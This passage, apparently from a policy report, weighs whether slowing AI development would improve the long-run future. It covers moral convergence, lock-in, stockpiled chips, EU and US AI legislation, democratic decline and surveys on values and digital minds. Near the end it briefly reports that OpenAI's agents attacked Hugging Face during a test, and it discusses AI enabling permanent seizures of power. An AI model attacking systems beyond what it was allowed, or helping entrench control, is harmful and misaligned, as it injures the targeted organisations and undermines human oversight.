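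Another civilisation may replace ours even if humans go extinct. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If no species did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at roughly 50%. Someone who expected these civilisations to be as good as a human one should value preventing extinction perhaps 75% less than if nothing replaced humanity. Doubts about whether we can influence the quality of the future therefore also weaken the case for preventing extinction.

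### Would everyone reach the same moral view?

The quality of the future could also be much the same whenever the transition happens and whoever wins, if people's moral views eventually converge. Given enough time and good advice, even a dictator might discover what makes a future valuable and want to bring it about.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, examines this hope. Convergence would have to be widespread, accurate and motivating, so that most people with power reached the right view and acted on it. They think this is unlikely even if no early lock-in or other disaster prevents it.

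People widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are valuable, but these are useful for almost any goal, so the agreement may not survive technology that can satisfy each goal separately. One person might want minds in permanent bliss, and another might want minds that pursue and fulfil ambitions. Better medicine helps both people today, but a world designed for one could be nearly worthless to the other.

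Past moral progress is also an uncertain guide. People today judge earlier values by their own, so history tends to look like progress to them. Democracy and equality may have spread because they suited industrial economies that needed educated workers, and this pressure could vanish once AI does the work. Chickens cannot campaign for their own rights as women and oppressed minorities did, and designers could create digital minds that never complain.

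Superintelligent advisers would correct many factual and logical errors. But if there are objective moral truths, they may seem so strange that people refuse to act on them or avoid learning them. If there are none, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. Even two people who both want to maximise happiness could disagree about which experiences are best.

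Greater wealth might help by making it easier to be altruistic, because a person with a million times today's income could satisfy every personal want and give the rest away. But there is little evidence for this so far. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

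Patient altruists might also come to own more of the world by saving more than others, but this would take far longer than any likely slowdown. If their wealth grew one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's, it would rise by about 10% relative to everyone else's in a decade and take more than 230 years to rise tenfold.

This case against convergence depends on how narrow the range of highly valuable futures is. If a free, healthy and prosperous civilisation achieves most of the value that any future could, broad agreement may be enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a future can lose most of that value through small moral errors, so in their view partial agreement usually falls short.

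They are more hopeful about trade between people who still disagree. A majority could build a comfortable society in the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to a minority that wants as many happy lives as possible. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill's estimate of F was below 1%. Largely because of arguments like this, he raised it to about 10%, and later settled on 5% to 10%.

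The outcome of trade depends on political conditions. If only a few people hold power, it may be that none of them has the best moral views. A majority could ban what a minority values most. Groups could also extort concessions by threatening to create things that others find terrible, such as suffering animals. If they carried out these threats, even a small amount of resulting suffering could cancel much of the good.

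The timing of a bargain over resources can also matter. A person who mainly wants a comfortable life might give up a claim to distant galaxies today in return for guaranteed comfort. Once that person is very rich, more comfort is worth little to them, and owning galaxies may seem more attractive. A slowdown would help if people agreed on how to share resources while they still had ordinary needs. Plan A would make people very rich before they decided how to divide the galaxies, which might make agreement harder to reach.

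### How early choices could become permanent

Even if moral views would converge over thousands of years, a lock-in could come first. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could enforce a set of rules indefinitely. Forethought adds that this could happen without a world government. A single country could enforce its own rules this way at home, and two countries could bind each other with a treaty if each could verify that the other's police and military AI would obey it.

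Other technologies could have a similar effect. Rulers who stopped ageing would have more reason to hold on to power, because they could enjoy it for centuries. A dictator could fill the world with minds designed to approve of the regime and would then hardly need surveillance. Ordinary people might also alter their own minds in ways that prevented later change. A believer could choose to become incapable of doubt, and social pressure could lead others to do the same to prove their loyalty.

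Rivals or surprises could still overturn a regime despite long lives and stable beliefs, but both threats may become rarer. Once people have discovered nearly every possible technology, no new invention will upset the balance of power. If defence is also much easier than attack, for example between distant star systems, whoever first settles a region could keep it for as long as they liked.

Such control could be gained in stages. Forethought uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which each period in power provides the means to secure a longer one. A government might secure ten years in power, use them to secure another twenty, and then use those to secure another forty. The American founders may already have begun something like this, because the liberal values in their constitution have lasted for over 250 years and could shape the rules of a world after superintelligence.

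Whether this process leads to permanent control depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If a government had a 10% chance of failing in each of these doubling periods, it would have about a 35% chance of lasting through ten of them, or some 10,000 years, and would almost certainly fall in the end. If the risk started at 10% and halved each period, its chance of lasting forever would be about 81%. Past rulers never managed to keep lowering the risk this way, but Forethought argues that AI could make it possible.

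This supports the view that conditions at lock-in matter, but it also complicates the choice of when to delay. The point of no return could come years before anyone has the technology for a complete lock-in. A slowdown would have a better chance of changing the result if it began while power was still divided. If it began after one government had become dominant, it might only give that government time to secure its control over the next period.

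### Stored computing power

Slowing AI research does not necessarily slow chip production, so one worry is that computing power could accumulate during a delay. Tom Davidson calls these stored chips "dry tinder". He estimates that the chips stored up under Plan A would make an intelligence explosion 25 times as fast if the agreement broke down in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it broke down in 2040.

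The speed-up would be smaller if some research steps took a fixed time however many chips were available. The table shows how a year-long explosion would change if part of that year could not be shortened and the rest sped up as Davidson estimates. The fixed shares are illustrative.

| Part of the year that more chips cannot shorten | Length after a breakdown in 2033 | Length after a breakdown in 2040 |
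|---|---|---|
| None | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 5% | 32 days | 19 days |
| 10% | 50 days | 37 days |
| 25% | 102 days | 92 days |

Even a small fixed part makes the additional danger between 2033 and 2040 much smaller than one would expect from the jump from 25 to 600. AI systems might find ways around some of the waiting, but to cancel this effect they would have to find nearly all of those ways almost at once. Still, an explosion that took five weeks instead of a year would leave legislatures and courts almost no time to respond, so a failed slowdown could lower F.

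Published algorithms would accumulate along with chips, and anyone who broke the agreement could start using all the ones it had forbidden. More companies and countries would also own enough chips to attempt an intelligence explosion, so there would be more potential violators to watch.

Davidson's preferred alternative, limiting chips first and relying on better software, would remove most of the stored computing power, but it has drawbacks. Developers can use extra chips to run large models that reason in readable text, whereas software improvements may lead to smaller models whose reasoning humans can't read. Better algorithms also leak more easily than chips. Developers could reduce this risk by favouring algorithms that work well only at a very large scale, or that run poorly on the hardware available to secret projects.

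Some readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to go further and dismantle the chip industry. A Plan A co-author thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but warned that a secret project with 100,000 chips, which would gain little advantage in a world full of data centres, might gain a large one if everyone else had given theirs up. Large legal stocks of chips therefore make secret projects less dangerous, but they also make a breakdown of the agreement more dangerous. Which effect matters more depends on whether inspectors are better at finding hidden chips than governments are at keeping agreements.

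Another commenter estimated that tight limits on chip supply alone could in many cases delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years, even if algorithms kept improving. If so, a long slowdown doesn't have to build up computing power.

### What each argument predicts

If technological determinism is right, when one company holds back, its rivals should soon build what it would have built. A binding agreement among all large developers should also fail quickly, or else end with the same kinds of systems controlled by the same kinds of people. Evidence against determinism would be such an agreement lasting for years while companies built a successful industry around tools that assist workers. The eventual arrival of superintelligence would not show which side was right, because most supporters of a slowdown expect it too.

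If the quality of the future is already settled, extra time should barely change the conditions likely to matter at lock-in. Researchers could test this by comparing periods of slow and fast AI progress, tracking how many companies and governments control frontier AI, whether courts can overrule them, and whether laws protect digital minds. If these conditions did change with extra time, anyone who still thought quality was settled would have to explain why the changes don't affect the long-run outcome, and nobody could check that explanation directly.

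If moral convergence occurs, people who begin with opposed values should move closer together as they reflect with better information, and should then act on their new views even against their own interests. Agreement on factual questions alone would not show moral convergence. Convergence would look less likely if people chose AI advisers that protected their existing beliefs.

According to the argument about stored computing power, a burst of progress should follow the end of limits on research, and the burst should be larger if more chips have accumulated. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, a threefold rise in computing power during a halt should make later progress roughly twice as fast. That estimate is for research done by AI systems, so the burst could be smaller while humans still do much of the work. Limits on chip production should lead to little or no burst. If chips accumulated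 during a halt and progress then resumed only at its old pace, Davidson's concern would be much weaker.

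## Evidence on how fast law and institutions adapt

A slowdown can improve the rules in force at lock-in only if legislatures and regulators use the added time to write better ones. AI law since 2021 provides some evidence on whether they would. The European Union has spent years on a single statute, while some American states have legislated within months.

### The EU AI Act from proposal to enforcement

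The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets duties for providers of general-purpose models. It sets stricter duties for "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, these systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

The table shows how long each stage took. Most dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The date of the political agreement comes from a European Commission press release (2024), and the original date for AI in regulated products comes from *Application of the AI Act*, a page by the Belgian regulator BIPT.

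| Stage | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament and member states reach a political agreement | 9 December 2023 | 32 |
| Parliament and Council sign the final text | 13 June 2024 | 38 |
| The Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 |
| The first bans apply | 2 February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| Regulators can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 63 |
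| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | 79 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products apply | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | 87 |

A company that sells software for screening job applicants will therefore not have to meet the high-risk duties until more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act. For AI inside a medical device, the wait is more than seven years.

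AI changes much faster than this. MacAskill and Moorhouse's 2025 paper estimates that AI research work grows 25-fold a year, which means it doubles every 2.6 months. At that rate, it would double about 31 times in 79 months, although an estimate made for 2025 may not hold for the whole period. Even if it doubled only once a year, it would still double more than six times.

Counting doublings overstates the problem for some rules. A duty to test hiring software for bias still makes sense after the software improves. But the 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers wrote most of the present ones after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If the EU had finished the Act in 18 months, the law would probably have had far fewer rules for the models that now matter most. The slow procedure improved the law in this case, but only because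 AI kept advancing in the meantime.

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the dates on which the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems apply. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have applied. The regulation gives two main reasons for the delay: technical standards and guidance were late, and countries were late in setting up the authorities that had to supervise companies.

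These reasons support different conclusions about how much extra time helps. Standards turn a broad duty, such as making a system accurate and robust, into tests that a company can run. Writing standards is technical work, and the people doing it may have needed longer. Setting up an authority mostly takes a political decision, money and staff. Member states had a year from the Act's entry into force, until 2 August 2025, to designate theirs. An extra year helps a committee that is halfway through a standard more than it helps a government that has not made the task a priority.

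The Commission must publish guidelines for AI in regulated products by 1 August 2027. If the guidelines and the standards are ready on time, that would suggest the main problem was that the original schedule was too short. A second postponement would suggest it was that the work expands to fill whatever time is available.

The postponement also has a lasting effect, because a high-risk system that is lawfully on the market before the duties apply can stay there without meeting them unless its design changes significantly. Later copies of the same model are exempt too. The 16-month delay for stand-alone systems therefore allows more products to enter the market under the old rules, and some of these products may remain in use for years. Slower AI development would reduce this problem because fewer new systems would appear while regulators caught up.

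The EU can act faster when a deadline is close. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and it became law eight months later. The National Law Review warns companies not to mistake it for a broad pause on regulation, since other parts of the Act still apply. The same regulation also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

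### Faster laws in three American states

California passed its frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, and brought it into effect in less than a year. The law requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois followed with similar laws.

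| State and law | Introduced | Signed | In effect | Months from bill to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 12 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 5 March 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 22 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Unclear | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | At least 7, or 19 for audits |

The California dates come from Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. For New York, the introduction date comes from the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, and the signing date from PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*. The Illinois bill has no clear starting date because it began in January 2025 as an amendment to a law on predatory loans (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures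 Act (SB 315)*), so its months in the table run from the state Senate's vote on 21 May 2026.

Measured from when each law was proposed, California took less than a fifth as long as the EU to get enforceable rules for general-purpose models. But California's law, SB 53, mainly requires companies to disclose information, which is easier to legislate than detailed requirements for many kinds of product. In 2024, California's legislature had also passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Counted from the start of that year, California took two years to get enforceable rules.

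After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. SB 53 followed their recommendations. An analysis by the California State Assembly calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". People who feared that the first bill would regulate the wrong things can see this as an improvement, while those who wanted binding safety requirements can say the extra year weakened the law.

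New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025 but did not send it to Governor Kathy Hochul until 9 December, 180 days later. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed it on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law. The New York Law Journal (2025) reports that technology companies and other interested parties pressed her to soften the bill. The final law gives a state regulator broad power to write and enforce rules, which could help New York respond to new problems without passing another statute.

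Illinois went further than California or New York. Its law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, as the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Months of revision weakened the bills in California and New York, but Illinois legislators could start from those two existing laws and add to them. With only three states, this difference could easily be a coincidence.

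Laws passed quickly also may not last. Eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). California has postponed a separate law, the AI Transparency Act, which was due to take effect in January 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

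### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe what these legislatures would have done if AI had developed more slowly. Rapid progress gives them less time but also a reason to act. The EU might never have written its rules for general-purpose models if chatbots had not become popular so quickly. Newsom might also have vetoed SB 53 if models had looked no more powerful in 2025 than in 2024.

The state laws are not independent evidence either, because New York aligned its law with California's and Illinois followed both. Looking only at laws that passed also leaves out legislatures that had as much time and passed none. The dates of the enacted laws show how quickly legislators acted, but not whether the rules reduce harm. California's law has been in force for less than a year, and Illinois will not require audits until 2028.

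A researcher could learn more about whether extra time helps by listing unfinished tasks before a slowdown begins, such as writing standards, staffing authorities or passing a law on digital minds, and then checking which ones governments complete. But a large slowdown would probably follow an alarming incident or an election, either of which might speed up legislation by itself. The results could therefore make the extra time look more useful than it was.

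### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Technology tends to change faster than law, which is known as the pacing problem. The term predates AI companies' proposals for "pacing", which is one possible response to the problem. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei observes that in four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Congress can take several years to pass a law. Amodei thinks this slowness is often sensible, because governments have grave powers and shouldn't use them hastily.

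Slow institutions can delay benefits as well as protections. A new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European approval, and AI could greatly increase the number of candidate drugs. Amodei wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI simulations in place of some experiments. Regulators can do this before the simulations work.

Other rules are hard to write in advance. In 1980, David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's development, people can still change it easily but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, companies and customers may depend on it so heavily that changing it is expensive or politically impossible.

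A slowdown helps with this dilemma if it lengthens the period in which people know the effects and can still do something about them. In an invented example, the main effects of an AI system developed at full speed become clear after two years, and the system becomes very hard to change after five. The table shows what happens at half speed, depending on what determines each date.

| Case | Effects become clear | System becomes hard to change | Time to act |
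|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Year 2 | Year 5 | 3 years |
| Half speed, both dates depend on AI progress | Year 4 | Year 10 | 6 years |
| Half speed, but effects emerge with calendar time | Year 2 | Year 10 | 8 years |
| Half speed, but dependence grows with calendar time | Year 4 | Year 5 | 1 year |

The EU took 63 months to go from a proposal to enforceable rules for general-purpose models. A legislature that slow would act too late in the first and last cases, but one as fast as California's would have just enough time in the last. A slowdown helps most when harms take years to appear in systems already in use. It could backfire if people became dependent on those systems before more advanced ones revealed the danger. For example, employers could build their businesses around AI agents during a slowdown and then resist any law restricting the agents.

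Transparency laws let governments act before AI's effects are clear. According to Amodei, Anthropic suspected in 2023 and 2024 that AI might help someone make biological weapons, but did not know exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them. It feared that detailed rules would burden companies while missing the most important dangers, so in 2025 it supported laws requiring disclosure. Legislators could then use the disclosed evidence to write more precise rules. Amodei now wants independent testing and a government power to block dangerous models. He runs Anthropic, which these laws regulate, so he has a stake in which rules are considered premature, but the laws he now supports would restrict Anthropic more than the earlier ones did.

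### Learning from exposure

If institutions learn mainly by dealing with real AI systems, slowing AI also slows their learning. The EU's ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images supports this objection. The AI Act signed in 2024 didn't contain the ban, and the EU added it two years later in response to the "deployment and widespread use" of such systems. Experience also led the EU to relax its rules on AI training for companies' staff, because strict requirements suited some firms poorly and raised their costs.

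Written warnings had not persuaded most policymakers that AI could seriously threaten cybersecurity. Amodei thinks one of Anthropic's own models, Claude Mythos Preview, proved that it could, and that policymakers have since become more willing to act.

The harm from sexual images came from many people using available tools, so lawmakers would have learned about it even if companies had stopped training stronger models. A slowdown that left existing systems in use would therefore preserve much of this learning, and might improve it by giving regulators time to study one generation of AI properly before the next replaced it. The cybersecurity warning, by contrast, came from a new capability. A slowdown would have delayed both the warning and the danger, and governments might have done little in the meantime.

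People can also learn from exposure too late. A legislature can respond to a harmful image tool after the first victims complain, but it may have no second chance after a coup carried out with AI. For harms like that, people have to learn partly from exercises and tests on weaker systems rather than from experience. These work best if the weaker systems closely resemble the dangerous ones, which is why people disagree about when a slowdown should happen.

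### Whether a pause in 2023 would have come too early

Koh and Sanguanmoo judge with hindsight that the 2023 call for a six-month pause was premature, and compare it with an appeal Samuel Butler made in 1872. Butler wrote that he feared the speed at which machines were changing, not any machine that then existed, and went on to argue for destroying the more advanced ones. He made this argument at a time when nobody could have written useful rules for a computer.

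In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei says slowing AI development "made little sense" in 2023 because developers had no good use for the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying them to understand the risks of later models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models are much more informative, so developers could now learn more in the same amount of time.

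His argument is strong for alignment research but weaker for law. Governments could train officials, found a supervisory authority or agree on how to inspect a data centre without a capable model. In March 2023 the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. A six-month pause would not have brought its deadlines forward, but AI might have been six months less advanced when the Act came into force. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries that governments' recent actions are "at least a year out of step" with AI. If so, the pause could have closed up to half of the gap.

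They could also have closed none of it. Amodei recalls that most policymakers in 2023 saw AI as an ordinary consumer technology, so many of them might have spent the six months on other matters. The pause would then have used up political support for slowing AI that may have been more valuable later. But companies and governments would have practiced agreeing on a limit and checking that everyone kept to it, while mistakes would still have done little harm.

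The absence of serious harm since 2023 is weak evidence that the pause was unnecessary, because a risky choice can turn out well by luck. Koh and Sanguanmoo also wrote the current version of their paper in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The attack did little damage, but Amodei thinks a more capable group of agents that was just as badly aligned could have caused a catastrophe. The attack makes the record since 2023 less reassuring, though it does not show that a six-month pause in 2023 would have prevented it.

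### Which way institutions are moving

Waiting is more attractive if institutions are improving than if they are getting worse. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg measures democracy with the help of more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its main index runs from 0 to 1 and combines measures of free elections, civil liberties, the rule of law, and checks on the executive by courts and legislatures.

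Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) find in *Democracy Report 2026* that democracy has declined on every version of this index. The average country is back at its 1995 level, 10% below its 2012 peak. When countries are weighted by population, the world is back at its 1978 level, 30% below its 2003 peak. In 2025, 44 countries were becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic, compared with 12 and 27 twenty years earlier.

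The decline includes countries that matter greatly for AI. In the United States, the index of legislative constraints on the executive lost a third of its value in 2025 and reached its lowest point in over 100 years, though elections remained stable. The United Kingdom and Italy are among the ten countries newly listed as becoming more autocratic.

The population-weighted index fell by an average of about 1.6% a year from its peak. In the earlier invented example, F was 12% under an accountable legislature and 4% under a single company, and the legislature had a 75% chance of controlling superintelligence. If that chance also fell by 1.6% a year, a two-year delay would, by a rough calculation, lower F from 10% to about 9.8%. To make up the loss, the slowdown would have to raise S from 80% to about 81.6%. That gain in safety is modest, but a longer delay would require a larger one.

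V-Dem's index has no established link to the quality of AI governance, so the calculation only illustrates the size of the problem. The EU and three American states wrote AI laws while democracy was declining. The scores also rely on expert judgement, which may become too pessimistic when the news is bad. Trends can also reverse. Nord and colleagues report that 70% of autocracies that begin to democratise succeed. A forecast made in 2000 that extended the gains of the late 20th century would have been badly wrong, and extending today's losses could be a similar mistake.

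Poor institutions today are also a reason not to hurry, because a fast transition would leave decisions about superintelligence to the governments now in power. A delay past the 2026 and 2028 elections could leave those decisions to a better government if the US Congress is only temporarily weak, but if its weakness is part of a longer decline, each election may leave it with less power to use the extra time well.

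## Surveys of how values change and of who wants a slowdown

A delay could improve the future even if laws and institutions stayed the same, provided people's values improved before lock-in. The amount of moral change to expect in one, ten or thirty years depends largely on whether adults revise their views or keep the ones they grew up with.

### Whether adults change their minds

Sociologists have two main explanations for shifts in public opinion. One is that adults update their beliefs as they learn new things. The other is that people form lasting dispositions when young, so average opinion changes as younger generations replace older ones, a process called cohort replacement. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares these explanations using repeated interviews with the same people.

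Suppose a woman opposes a policy in 2006 and supports it in 2008. If she really changed her mind, her 2010 answer should resemble her 2008 answer more than her 2006 answer. If she has a settled view and her answers vary around it, both earlier answers should predict the 2010 answer equally well.

Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, which interviewed three panels of about 2,000 American adults between 2006 and 2014. Each panel was interviewed three times, two years apart. In *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, a version of the same paper, they describe the results as complex but somewhat more consistent with settled dispositions. Most changes did not last, and those that did were somewhat more common among younger adults and on prominent public issues. A different statistical method,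 applied to more than 500 questions from the same survey, gives stronger evidence that most answers reflect dispositions people developed before adulthood.

However, these panels followed each person for only four years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six much longer panels and a model in which early experience has lasting effects but adults can still change. It cites growing evidence that people's attitudes and values shift after major life transitions. But according to *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, researchers generally agree that lasting change in most attitudes is uncommon in adulthood.

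People's values can also change without changing their society's average. If parenthood made people more cautious, for example, the average would stay much the same as long as a similar share of adults had young children each year. Adults changing their minds during a slowdown would produce moral change across society only if more of them moved in one direction than the other.

This can happen quickly when an issue is new. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% of American adults in February and March to 61% in June and July. Almost all the respondents answered both times, and opposition rose just as much among them. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country fell only from 42% to 39%. People may change their position on a specific question within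 months while keeping their broader outlook. Only later interviews could show whether the new opposition lasts.

### What cohort replacement could do in thirty years

Cohort replacement is slower but easier to predict. If nobody changes their mind, the average moves by

share of adults replaced each year × gap between newcomers and those they replace × years

If 2% of adults are replaced each year, and newcomers are 20 percentage points more likely to hold a view than the people they replace, the share of adults who hold it rises by about 4 points during a ten-year delay. The table shows the result for other gaps and lengths of delay.

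| Gap between newcomers and those they replace | One year | Ten years | Thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.2 points | 2 points | 6 points |
| 20 points | 0.4 points | 4 points | 12 points |
| 40 points | 0.8 points | 8 points | 24 points |

If the gap were 20 points, a view held by 45% of adults would take twelve and a half years to reach a majority. Two per cent a year is also a fairly high rate of replacement. About 4 million Americans turn 18 each year in an adult population of roughly 265 million, which is closer to 1.5%. Longer lives or medicine that stopped ageing would slow replacement further.

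Some moral views have changed much faster than this. Support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose from about 27% in 1996 to about 70% in the early 2020s. Even if support were 40 points higher among new cohorts than among the older ones they replaced, cohort replacement would account for only about 20 points of that rise, which means many adults must have changed their minds. Opposition to local data centres rose in 2026 by as much as cohort replacement would shift opinion in thirty years with a 20-point gap.

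A one-year delay would therefore bring almost no moral change unless it coincided with a movement that was already persuading adults. A ten-year delay could settle a question on which opinion was already almost evenly divided. A thirty-year delay could change the majority view on many questions, but few proposed slowdowns are that long.

### Whether countries become more alike

Extra time would be especially useful for a global agreement on AI if countries' values were converging. The World Values Survey, which began in 1981, gives some evidence on whether they are. By 2022, 76 countries had taken part at least twice, with about 406,000 respondents, and every round had included the same 40 questions about values.

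National averages moved further apart on 27 of those 40 questions. The spread between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 61% on euthanasia. Between the first and last surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Most of the divergence was between rich Western countries and the rest of the world on tolerance and personal freedom, while neighbouring countries became more alike.

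The trend has slowed. Among 33 countries with data from each of three decades, values were more distinctive in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but their distinctiveness did not change significantly in the 2010s. The forty questions also cover only part of morality, and none is about digital minds or who should own other star systems. Still, the results are evidence against the hope that time alone will bring countries to agree. A treaty on the values of AI systems might be no easier to negotiate in 2056 than today.

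MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for bargains between differing moral views. Diverging values are less of an obstacle to such bargains, which wouldn't require parents in Australia and Pakistan to raise their children in the same way.

### Growth and tolerance

A slowdown could also make values worse if it reduced economic growth. In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman argues that rising living standards make a society more tolerant, more democratic and more willing to help its poor. People judge their standard of living against their own past and against what others have. When most people are doing better than before, they mind less if others catch up. When their incomes stagnate, they defend their position more fiercely, often against immigrants and minorities.

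Friedman supports this mainly with history. The US civil rights laws of the 1960s came during a long boom, while hard times for farmers in the 1880s and 1890s came before harsher racial segregation. He acknowledges that the Great Depression only partly fits this pattern. It helped bring the Nazis to power in Germany, but in the United States it led to the New Deal and a broader sense of shared responsibility.

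The World Values Survey gives his claim mixed support. Countries with similar incomes tend to have similar values, and rich Western countries have become more tolerant as they have grown richer. Between 2000 and the early 2020s, income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong, from about $25,000 to $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. Growth may encourage tolerance everywhere, but much more strongly in some cultures than in others. V-Dem's figures also count against a simple link, because the average country has become less democratic since 2012 even though the world economy grew in most of those years.

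Even if Friedman is right, slowing frontier AI need not stop living standards from rising. If income per person grows 2% a year, it rises by about 22% in ten years and 81% in thirty, which may be enough for most people to feel better off than before. A fast transition could raise output enormously but lower the wages of many workers, who by Friedman's reasoning could then become less tolerant. His argument therefore counts most strongly against a slowdown severe enough to cause stagnation, or one that also kept existing AI out of use.

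### Change without improvement

None of these surveys measures moral progress. A liberal Australian may see the declining emphasis on obedience as an improvement, while a traditional Pakistani may see the opposite trend as one. Someone who suspects that most people's present values are seriously flawed therefore can't assume that the values of 2056 will be better.

How a change in values comes about is some evidence of whether it is an improvement. If people abandon a view after learning that it rests on a factual mistake, or after hearing from people it harms, there is reason to think the new view is better. Cohort replacement gives no such reason, because the average view can shift without anyone considering an argument. Young people may have grown up with better information than their grandparents, or they may have picked up whatever values were popular. If a slowdown left today's chatbots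 in use, a new generation might get some of its opinions from AI systems trained by a few companies.

A delay can also be useful without improving people's values on average, for instance if it gives a minority time to persuade lawmakers not to make a decision permanent. Experiments are suited to testing whether people reach better judgements when they deliberate, because researchers can change one condition at a time.

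### What specialists expect for digital minds

Most people have never had to consider digital minds, so present values about them may be seriously inadequate. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important, and they advise caution about the exact figures.

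The median participant thought there was a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle. The median estimate of the chance that someone will have created one was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 65% by 2100. If the first came from machine learning by 2040, participants expected numbers to grow quickly, with a median estimate that within five years digital minds might together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans.

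Participants expected public morality to adjust more slowly. The median forecast was that ten years after the first digital mind, half of citizens would want to protect such minds from harm and 30% would support civil rights for them, such as self-ownership. If cohort replacement then added four points a decade, support for civil rights would take another fifty years to reach half. They also thought the typical citizen would greatly underestimate how much digital minds can benefit or suffer. Some suggested people would be more generous once they were richer, which is close to Friedman's argument.

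Caviola and Saad also asked participants to rate a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040, compared with having none, from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), leaving aside whether anyone could enforce it. The median answer was 5 and the most common was 6. Of the 65 respondents, 8 thought a moratorium would be bad.

Most of the reasons for the moratorium concerned the quality of the future. Researchers could learn more about consciousness and how to design happier minds, while governments built suitable institutions. Some participants also feared that a rapid increase in digital minds would leave too little energy and computing power for digital minds or humans to flourish. They thought people would lose little from the delay, since they could still use AI systems that lack experiences. The main safety argument was that enforcing the moratorium might slow AI in general and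 give researchers more time for alignment.

The objections to a ban also concern quality and safety. Computing power could accumulate until 2040, and digital minds could then arrive suddenly and in vast numbers. Society would lose the chance to experiment with a few early ones while mistakes were still small. A ban might also become permanent, which would be a great loss if many of these minds would have had good lives. Some participants thought digital minds might be easier to align because they could have more human-like motives. Others feared that research would move to secret projects or to countries outside the agreement.

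The forecasts make the case for a moratorium less clear than the ratings suggest. If the chance of digital minds by 2040 is 40%, there is a 60% chance that the moratorium would not delay any. Without an agreed test for whether a system has experiences, regulators might also have to restrict many systems that have none. The moratorium could then become a broad slowdown, with different drawbacks from the narrower policy the participants rated.

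### What Americans say about the pace of AI

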